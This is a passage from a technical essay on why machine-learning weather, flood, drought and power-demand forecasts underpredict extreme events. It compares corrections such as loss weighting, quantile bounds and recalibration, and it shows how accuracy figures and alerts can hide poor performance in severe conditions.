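| Multiply by 1.29, to match the observed spread | 0.45 | 227 | 91 | 136 |
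| Multiply by 1.67, to remove the average shortfall in the worst droughts | 0.67 | 607 | 150 | 457 |
| No change, but warn at a forecast of -1.2 or below | 0.40 | 607 | 150 | 457 |

Stretching the forecasts to match the observed spread gives the right number of warnings, but three in five are false. After a stretched forecast of -2, the index averages only -1.55. Stretching also doesn't remove the shortfall, because the stretched forecasts average only -1.55 when the index is -2.

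The last two rows have identical warnings because multiplying by 1.67 turns a forecast of -1.2 into -2. Stretching the forecasts therefore has the same effect on warnings as changing the threshold, but it also makes the forecast values less accurate. The -1.2 threshold suits a user who should act at a 10% chance of extreme drought, since that is the chance after a forecast of -1.2.

Climate scientists call this practice inflation, and they argued about its use in statistical downscaling, which estimates local weather from coarse maps. In *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling* (1999), Hans von Storch objected that inflation treats all local variation as if the large-scale weather had determined it. He recommended adding random noise to represent the variation that the large-scale weather doesn't determine. In 2013, Douglas Maraun showed that quantile mapping, which adjusts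 model output until its distribution matches a station's record, causes the same problem when one coarse grid square stands for many stations. All the stations then vary together, and the extremes averaged over the area are too strong.

Adding noise with the missing variance of 0.4 gives the drought forecasts a realistic spread but doubles their squared error to 0.80. One noisy forecast is therefore a poor estimate on its own, but an ensemble of many gives the right chance of extreme drought. *EnScale* (2025), a generative model that adds local detail to climate simulations, works this way. It samples the large-scale weather and then the local weather that could accompany it, and its total variance is the sum of the variances from the two steps.

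Some forecasters shrink their forecasts on purpose. *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate* (2009) reduces the projected changes in British temperature and rainfall, because a smaller change has a lower expected error when the projection is uncertain. This is a reasonable way to minimize average error, but the reduced projections would be a poor basis for planning for the worst case.

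### Changing the training loss

Weights can apply to errors in a predicted number as well as to classes. *Event-Level Probabilistic Prediction of Extreme Rainfall over India Using Physics-Gated Latent Dynamics* (2026) counts squared errors five times when the observed rain is above the 95th percentile. For the storm with an 80% chance of 50-knot winds and a 20% chance of 120, counting squared errors five times when the winds reach 120 knots would raise the best single forecast from 64 knots to about 89.

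| Weight on the 120-knot outcome | Best forecast (knots) | Average error (knots) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 784 |
| 3 | 80 | +16 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 89 | +25 | 1,403 |
| 800 | 120 | +56 | 3,881 |

Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* that some systems for forecasting rain over the next few hours use loss weights as high as 800. Their model, HRRRCast, learns from NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model of the United States with 3 km grid squares. They raise the weight smoothly from 1 for ordinary values to 3 for rare ones. They do this only for hourly rain and radar echoes, whose strongest values are the rarest and matter most for severe weather.

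Carpenter and colleagues scored the results with the fractions skill score, which compares the share of nearby squares above a threshold in the forecast and in the observations, so a forecast can still score well if it puts a storm slightly out of place. Weighting the loss improved this score, mostly after the first few hours. A maximum weight of 3 worked best for radar echoes, and a weight of 5 did about as well as 3 for rain. They warn that stronger weights can raise such scores while making the overall distribution of forecast values less realistic.

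Even with the weights, HRRRCast still had trouble with the most intense storms. At the heaviest hourly rain tested in this comparison, 11.5 mm, the skill of a single HRRRCast forecast fell sharply after the first few hours. For the strongest radar echoes, HRRRCast placed storms better than HRRR did but broke them into too many small pieces.

Training on the full 3 km grid instead of every second point also helped, because skipping points corrupts the fine detail the model is supposed to learn. It required four times as much data and about six weeks of training on eight high-end processors.

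Another kind of loss restores fine detail without singling out extremes. Subich and colleagues, who measured the smoothing in GraphCast, start from the formula for squared error. For a forecast with spread s and correlation r, it can be rewritten as

mean squared error = (1 - s)² + 2s × (1 - r)

The first term penalizes features of the wrong strength. The second penalizes features in the wrong place, but a model can reduce that penalty by making every feature weaker. The adjusted loss removes this benefit by replacing the s in the second term with 1 whenever s is smaller than 1, separately for each wavelength. The loss is then lowest when the spread is 1, whatever the correlation. After further training with this loss, GraphCast kept realistic detail down to about 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before, and it forecast stronger tropical cyclones.

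As with stretching, restoring the full spread when the correlation is 0.5 raises the squared error from 0.75 to 1, and the map shows storms at full strength in places where they may not occur. An ensemble trained to produce realistic outcomes avoids this trade-off because its members can place the storm in different locations.

False alarms need their own penalty in such training. *AlignPre* (2026), a method for improving short-range rain forecasts, sets a separate false-alarm penalty at each rain threshold. Without that adjustment, the penalty for falsely forecasting extreme rain falls almost to zero because there are few real cases to balance against.

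### Quantile bounds

A quantile forecast adds a bound on how bad conditions could get, without changing the central forecast. If a 10% bound is correct, one outcome in ten should be worse than it. Funk, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Drought Forecasting*, tested two such bounds on one-month forecasts of the SPEI in Europe. They trained a neural network on data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2024, a period that included severe droughts.

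The first bound came directly from the network, trained with quantile loss on reanalysis data. The second came from the trained network's errors on 50 climate simulations that differed only in their natural variability. Subtracting one simulation's error from another's cancels any bias that the two share, and the average squared difference is twice the variance of the unpredictable part of the error. The second bound was set 1.28 standard deviations of that part below the central forecast, which is the 10% level of a normal distribution.

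| Share of outcomes worse than the 10% bound | Bound from reanalysis | Bound from climate simulations |
|---|---|---|
| All months | 30.3% | 17.9% |
| Drought (SPEI of -1.5 or lower) | 74.2% | about half |
| Extreme drought (-2 or lower) | 90.3% | 71.4% |

The first row covers all months, so it should read 10%, and the excess is a defect. The simulations removed more than half of that excess. The other rows group months by outcome, so even a perfect bound would do badly in those rows, and a forecaster with no information would miss every extreme drought.

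The network was close to that position. Its average error on the fine grid was 0.908, while always forecasting normal conditions gives an average error of 0.80 for an index that follows a bell curve. The comparison is rough because the test years were unusually dry. Weak skill is unsurprising because this version of the SPEI covers a single month and the network's inputs stop the month before.

Funk and colleagues suggest using a 5% or 2.5% bound to catch extreme drought, and note that wider bounds make forecasts less sharp. The ideal forecaster with an r² of 0.6 illustrates the size of this loss.

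| Bound | Distance below the central forecast | Weeks when the bound shows drought (-1 or lower) | Extreme droughts worse than the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 1.04 | 52% | 43% |
| 2.5% | 1.24 | 62% | 28% |

The 2.5% bound misses fewer than half as many extreme droughts as the 10% bound, but it indicates drought in most weeks, so a reader who treats it as a warning will soon ignore it.

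### Recalibrating on the events of interest

Recalibration can also target only the events that matter. Wessel and Allen's method does this for any chosen range of outcomes. They tested it on hourly German electricity prices, which fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, as happened in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020.

1. Divide the possible prices into ranges, here one for negative prices and four equally common ranges for the rest.
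2. For each past hour, find the range that contained the actual price, and the position of that price within the same part of the forecast.
3. For each range, learn a curve that spreads those positions evenly between 0 and 1, and apply it to that part of every new forecast.
4. Rescale the probability of each range until its average matches the observed frequency.

The correction doesn't require knowing what will happen, because it adjusts the negative-price part of every forecast, including those for hours when the price stays positive.

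| Forecasts for 2019 and 2020 | Calibration error for negative prices | Occurrence ratio for negative prices | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, uncorrected | 0.0611 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Standard recalibration | 0.0636 | 0.97 | 2.67 |
| Recalibration by range | 0.0051 | 1.05 | 2.70 |

Standard recalibration treats all hours alike and slightly increased the error for negative prices. Recalibration by range cut that error by more than 90% but worsened the average score by 2%. It did not improve the forecast frequency of negative prices, which went from about 6% too low to 5% too high. The uncorrected network overstated how far prices would fall below zero, so in this case recalibration by range made the forecasts of severe events milder.

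The bigger drawback is that the correction needs a lot of data. Wessel and Allen refit it every week on the previous 182 days, which contain about 83 hours of negative prices (1.9% of the total). The same window would contain about half a week of exceptional drought. A drought forecaster would have to pool records from decades or many regions and assume that the model's errors are similar across them.

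A correction that also uses the current weather can do more, as AIFS-TC did for rapidly intensifying hurricanes.

### Generated storms as training data

Weighting cannot help with events missing from the record, and extra weight on past drought years made almost no difference to forecasts of the 2012 corn harvest. Generative models can supply more examples. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) present StormGen, which generates the rest of a storm hour by hour from its first hours of rain and a requested duration and intensity. They trained it on 268 storms from a decade of HRRR rainfall over southeast Texas.

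Of the most severe 2% of reference storms, 45% had a close counterpart in StormGen's generated catalogue. For catalogues of the same size, the figure was 33% for storms taken from the HRRR record and 3% for recorded storms moved to new locations. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so the generated catalogue appears to have been about as good as a real one of the same size.

In a harder test, Tsao and colleagues removed the 96 most extreme storm sequences from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each from its opening rain. For a typical storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. StormGen can therefore go beyond its training range, at least for rain. But the researchers told it to generate an extreme storm each time, so the test does not show that it could forecast one.

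StormGen's storms also tend to be too long and too wet. StormGen generated 64 versions of Harvey from one hour of its rain. Their median 24-hour rainfall over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in HRRR. Tsao and colleagues say the frequencies and amounts need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such storms occur.

The catalogue was built for flood planning, and its builders did not train a forecaster on it, so any benefit for underprediction is still a conjecture. A forecaster trained on these storms would learn their excess rain. Extreme storms would also be more frequent in its training data than in reality, which would distort its probabilities just as oversampling does.

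In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data*, Yakout, Maiti and colleagues (2026) address training directly by generating synthetic satellite images of tropical cyclones. Their rarest class had 202 images out of 140,514. Their main result measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, which is little evidence of whether a forecaster would learn anything from them beyond what the 202 originals show.

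### Matching the correction to the cause

None of these corrections adds information that the model's inputs lack. In the road-icing forecasts, both hits and false alarms improved only when Yi and Seo gave the model new data.

| Cause of the underprediction | Correction | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely category or the average hides a real risk | Publish the probability and let users set their own threshold | More false alarms |
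| Forecasts vary less than their correlation with outcomes justifies | Stretch them until the spread ratio equals the correlation | Very little, given a long enough record |
| The model blurs storms whose position or timing is uncertain | An ensemble of realistic outcomes, or a loss that preserves fine detail | More computing for the ensemble; higher squared error and misplaced storms for the loss |
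| The model has learned little from its few severe cases | Moderate weights, then recalibration | Distorted probabilities if the recalibration fails |
| A single number doesn't show how bad the outcome could be | A quantile bound | Bounds wide enough to catch extremes show danger most of the time |
| Probabilities are wrong only for extreme events | Recalibration on those events | Needs many past events, and slightly worsens the average score |
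| Severe events lie beyond the training data | Simulated or generated events, or a model without an output ceiling | Errors in the generated events, and unknown frequencies |
| The inputs don't reveal the event in advance | None of the above; only better inputs | The cost of collecting them |

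## Reporting the failure in flood, power and storm warning

Some underprediction remains after correction, so people who act on a forecast need to know how large it is in severe events. They usually see only an alert, an average accuracy figure or an error band, and any of these can hide how inaccurate the forecasts are in the worst conditions.

### A flood model with "zero false alarms"

*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents an ECMWF model that forecasts daily river flow worldwide. The model, also called AIFL, is an LSTM, the type of network found to have an output ceiling in Switzerland. Its developers trained it with squared error on 18,588 river basins, using reconstructed weather from 1980 to 2019. They then trained it further on ECMWF's operational weather forecasts, because those contain errors that reconstructed weather doesn't.

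The test covered 2,003 basins from January 2021 to September 2024. In the median basin, the correlation between forecast and observed flow was 0.81, and the average forecast flow almost exactly matched the average observed flow. These scores cover every day of the test, and most days had no flood.

The flood scores look very different. Taccari and colleagues issued alerts for 10-year floods, which a river reaches about once in ten years on average. They compared the forecast with either the model's own flood level, taken from a long simulation, or the level calculated from the river gauge.

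| Flood size | Hit rate, model's own levels | False alarm ratio, model's own levels | Hit rate, gauge levels | False alarm ratio, gauge levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 31% | 16% | 46% | 59% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the model's own levels, the false alarm ratio and the hit rate are both zero for floods with return periods of 10 years or more. A forecaster that never issues an alert would get the same two scores. The paper lists a precision of 100% for these floods, which is meaningless if the model issued no alerts for them.

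For 20-year floods judged by gauge levels, the table gives a hit rate of zero, although 12% of the alerts were correct. Both figures can't come from a single count of events, so they are probably medians across rivers. If so, a hit rate of zero means that at least half of the rivers with such a flood got no correct alert. That might also explain the figure in the paper's conclusion, that the model finds a third of 50-year floods, which otherwise contradicts the table. Knowing the number of floods behind each row would help to settle this. The test covers about 7,500 basin-years, so about 150 fifty-year floods would be expected.

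ECMWF's general-audience announcement, *AIFL* (2026), reports "zero false alarms across all return periods up to 50 years", but the paper gives false alarm ratios of 14% to 16% for floods with return periods of up to five years, even by the more favourable method. The announcement mentions that the model misses some events, "particularly the rarest ones", but gives no hit rate.

A river manager who reads this might be reassured by the absence of an alert. But if heavy rain gives a river a 2% chance of a 5-year flood tomorrow, the absence of an alert lowers that chance only to about 1.7% at a hit rate of 14%.

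The choice of flood level also affects how impressive a successful forecast looks. AIFL forecast high water at Straimont in Belgium six days before the peak of Storm Henk in January 2024. ECMWF calls the flood roughly a 1-in-20-year event, but by the gauge record it was about a 1-in-5-year event. It looks rarer only because the model's own 20-year level at that station is about 30% too low. The model also forecast about 70 cubic metres per second for the day after the peak, when the river carried 53, which was a false alarm for a 20-year flood by the model's own levels.

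The test counts an alert one day early as both a miss and a false alarm (the double penalty), even though the alert gives useful warning. The scores also overstate how well the model does further ahead, because every forecast in the table used weather forecasts made only one day ahead. When the developers used weather forecasts made ten days ahead, the model's median overall score fell from 0.66 to 0.22 (1 is perfect). Beyond five days, forecasts for the median river were worse than always forecasting the average flow.

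Taccari and colleagues attribute the low flood peaks to squared-error training. Across all test basins, the model's 10- and 20-year flood levels average about 90% of the observed ones, and in about 12% of basins they average only about two-thirds. But the typical spread ratio is 0.93, above the correlation of 0.81, so the model doesn't compress its everyday forecasts too much. The extra false alarms from stretching them would probably outweigh the benefit. The developers plan to forecast a full range of outcomes instead.

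### Demand for power in extreme cold

The February 2021 blackouts in Texas and nearby states were mainly a failure of supply. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body that oversees grid reliability, operators had to disconnect 23,418 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died. For over two days, the Texas operator, ERCOT, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of action, equal to nearly half its record winter demand. Early weather forecasts had helped the operators predict severe cold.

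Blackouts also make errors in demand forecasts hard to measure, because disconnected customers use no power. When NERC compared ERCOT's pre-season forecast of peak demand with demand on the evening of 15 February, it added about 20,000 MW of disconnected demand to the recorded figure. Developers should add the missing demand back or leave those hours out of the training data, because a model trained on the recorded figures would learn that demand falls in extreme cold.

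Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, is a clearer case of underforecast demand. Early on 23 December, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, forecast demand of 119,745 MW for eight the next morning. Sotkiewicz puts the error at 8.62%, so the forecast was more than 10,000 MW too low. *Winter Storm Elliott*, by the consultancy ScottMadden, reports that the forecast for Duke Energy Carolinas was about 10% too low.

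PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes demand that weekend as an extreme outlier in size and timing compared with the previous ten years. According to the report, demand in the early hours of 24 December, when it is normally low, was about 40,000 MW above the next-highest overnight low of the decade. A model trained on those ten years would have had no comparable night to learn from.

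These figures show that demand forecasts can fall far below actual demand in unusual cold. They don't show whether machine learning was to blame, because they don't separate the error of any machine-learning model from errors made by other methods or by the staff who adjust the forecasts.

The forecast of supply was worse than the forecast of demand. About 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable for the morning peak on 24 December. PJM had relied on data from plant owners, and often learned that a plant had failed only when it was due to start. PJM kept its own customers connected, but the neighbouring operators TVA and Duke had to disconnect some of theirs. An operator therefore needs to know the chance that demand will exceed available supply. Separate forecasts of demand and supply can badly understate that risk if each is a little optimistic.

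Cold weather doesn't always push electricity demand far above the forecast. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) describes 19 days in January and February 2026 when temperatures averaged 11°F below normal. Peak demand was 20,182 MW, only slightly above the forecast for a normal winter. According to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026), PJM's area was warmer than expected in late January, and closed schools and offices reduced demand. Even so, two of those days were among PJM's ten highest winter peaks.

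Official inquiries follow disasters, so judging whether an operator's forecasts run low also requires its forecasts of severe cold for weeks that proved uneventful. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, titles a chart of its own seasonal forecasts "Consistent under-forecast bias". A correction can reduce a bias that recurs across seasons, but may not reduce the error from a single bad weekend.

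Studies of load forecasting have begun to report results for extreme weather separately. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) tested 90% prediction intervals on American and European grid data. An ordinary LSTM's intervals contained the actual demand only 64.7% of the time in heatwaves and 67.2% in cold snaps, compared with 89.6% and 90.1% for the paper's own network. That network makes many forecasts with random changes to its internal calculations. These forecasts tend to differ more from one another when the weather is unlike the training data, which widens the interval.

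The LSTM's shortfall is probably a defect. Forecasters can usually predict heatwaves and cold snaps a day ahead, so a 90% interval should still contain about 90% of outcomes during them. But parts of the paper are unintelligible, so another team needs to confirm the figures.

### One error band for every class

Azizi, Abbasi and Asli Charandabi (2026), in *Comparative machine learning and deep learning approaches for agricultural drought monitoring*, show how a single error figure can mislead. Their system estimates monthly drought at 70 weather stations in Iran, and they tested it on the most recent fifth of a record from 2001 to 2022. They pooled all the test errors, found the error sizes that 50% and 90% of cases stay within, and attached these same two bands to every drought class.

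The errors differ greatly between classes. For SPEI-3, the root-mean-square error was 0.96 over all test cases but 2.28 in the 449 cases where the index fell below -1.5. In those cases, the estimates were too mild by 1.7 on average. Those cases made up about an eighth of the test cases but accounted for about two-thirds of the total squared error. The root-mean-square error for the remaining cases works out at about 0.6.

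Part of that contrast comes from selecting cases by outcome. The table instead groups 1,000 invented forecasts by forecast class, which is what the user sees. It uses a band of one index unit on either side.

| Forecast class | Forecasts | Outcomes inside the band | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drought | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Moderate drought | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Severe drought | 70 | 45 | 64% |
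| Extreme drought | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| All forecasts | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The band is correct across all forecasts combined, because the no-drought forecasts make up 70% of the total and have small errors. But when the forecast is for extreme drought, the outcome falls outside the band more than half the time. A water manager who plans for the worst value in the band would be unprepared in many of those cases.

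Developers can correct this by calculating a separate band for each forecast class and letting it extend further on the severe side if the errors do. Each class needs enough cases for this to work. With 30 forecasts of extreme drought, a 90% band depends on roughly the three largest errors, so a developer may have to combine neighbouring classes or regions. Publishing the number of cases beside each band lets users judge how far to trust it.

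Azizi and colleagues also use the bands to assign confidence labels, but their rule is flawed. A drought class has high confidence if it stays the same throughout the 50% band, low confidence if it changes within the 90% band, and medium confidence if it stays the same throughout the 90% band but not the 50% band. No class can meet the medium condition, because the 90% band contains the 50% band. A class that stays the same throughout the 50% band but changes within the 90% band is labelled both high and low.

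The system also limits the effect of forecast errors by basing severity mainly on a soil moisture index, for which the error was 0.80 overall and 0.87 in extreme cases. It uses SPEI-3 only to raise the warning level.

### Hurricane reports and Extreme Weather Bench

The US National Hurricane Center's yearly verification reports already follow much of this advice. They give the errors and biases of the center's forecasts by ocean basin and lead time, alongside those of a simple baseline, the computer models and the center's own forecasts from the previous five years.

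The center's separate score for rapid intensification, which also counts false alarms, still favours bold forecasts somewhat. A forecaster who predicts the average outcome rarely forecasts rapid intensification, so most of the cases in that forecaster's score will be storms that did intensify rapidly. An additional table of all cases in which the forecast probability passed some level, such as 20%, would be fairer to that forecaster.

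*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test for AI and physics-based weather models. The test contains cases from 2020 to 2024 in five categories: heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain). Where possible, it checks forecasts against weather stations, storm reports and cyclone records instead of ERA5. The scores reflect what harms people. For heatwaves, they include the error in the warmest night, because hot nights stop people from cooling down.

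To discourage exaggeration, the benchmark includes "marginal" events as well as severe ones. The results show why both are needed.

| Event | How the AI models did |
|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heatwave, 2021 | Only AIFS beat the physics-based model on the highest temperature at every lead time; none beat it on the warmest night |
| Marginal temperatures | All beat the physics-based model |
| Freezes | All had trouble with the lowest temperatures at longer lead times |
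| Severe thunderstorm outbreaks | Overall better than the physics-based model at outlining the area at risk |
| Marginal thunderstorm days | Generally forecast too much severe weather |
| Cyclone landfall, eastern hemisphere | Wind errors larger than the physics-based model's |

Developers would miss the overprediction on quieter days if they reported only the thunderstorm outbreaks, and the errors on warm nights if they reported only the average temperature error.

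The marginal events are a weaker safeguard for heat and cold. McGovern and colleagues define them as spells of ordinary weather, lasting at least five days, when temperatures stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles. These would not reveal a model that exaggerates only when a heatwave is building. Near misses, in which heat was forecast or threatened but didn't arrive, would be a better test. Cyclones and atmospheric rivers have no marginal events, so a model could improve its score on them by making every storm stronger.

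The benchmark doesn't yet score probabilities, and it doesn't cover drought or floods, though McGovern and colleagues plan to add them. They also note that some recent AI models train on all of ERA5, including the test years. Those models may already have learned from the storms in the benchmark.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes some of this reporting a legal duty. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including safety components used in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. General weather and flood forecasts for the public are not on that list. It is unclear whether a demand forecast for a power grid qualifies, because the Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function,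 such as water pressure monitors. An AI system that decides when to disconnect customers in an emergency would be more likely to qualify than a routine forecast.

The Act places three relevant duties on the provider of a high-risk system:

- **Accuracy.** Under Article 15, the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure.
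- **Instructions for use.** Under Article 13, these must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.
- **Incident reporting.** Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

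Article 15 does not explicitly require separate accuracy figures for each severity class, so a provider might declare one figure for all events. That would be hard to defend under Article 13 if the provider knows that accuracy falls in severe events, because severe weather is a foreseeable circumstance.

Incident reports, like official inquiries, follow only after harm, so authorities would also need the full record of alerts to judge a forecaster fairly.

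The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should take the date from the current text of the Act, since older guides give the original one.

### A model disclosure

A short disclosure can give users most of what they need. The example below is for an invented flood model, and its fallback rule uses only information the user has when the forecast arrives.

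| Item | Statement to users |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasts daily flow at 400 river gauges, one to five days ahead. The main forecast is the average of the possible flows, so a large flood will usually exceed it. |
| Test | The years 2021 to 2025, which the developers did not use in training. All scores below are for three days ahead. |
| 2-year floods or larger | 1,000 floods at gauges, from 90 storms. The model forecast 520 of them and raised 260 false alarms. |
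| 10-year floods or larger | 200 floods, from 14 storms. The model forecast 48 and raised 32 false alarms. |
| 50-year floods or larger | 40 floods, from 3 storms. The model forecast 2 and raised 3 false alarms. Three storms are too few for a reliable score. |
| Onset | For 10-year floods, the model forecast 16 of 148 when the river had not begun to rise, and 32 of 52 when it was already rising. |
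| Error band | The 90% band contained the actual flow in 90% of all forecasts, but in only 46 of the 80 forecasts of a 10-year flood or larger. |
| Training data | 1980 to 2019. The largest daily rainfall was 210 mm and the largest flow 140 mm. The model cannot forecast a flow above 95 mm. |
| No alert | The absence of an alert does not mean that a flood is unlikely. Check the forecast probability for each flood size. |
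| Fallback | If the chance of a 10-year flood is 5% or more, or forecast rain exceeds 210 mm in a day, use the physics-based ensemble and call the duty forecaster. Never cancel a warning because of this model alone. |
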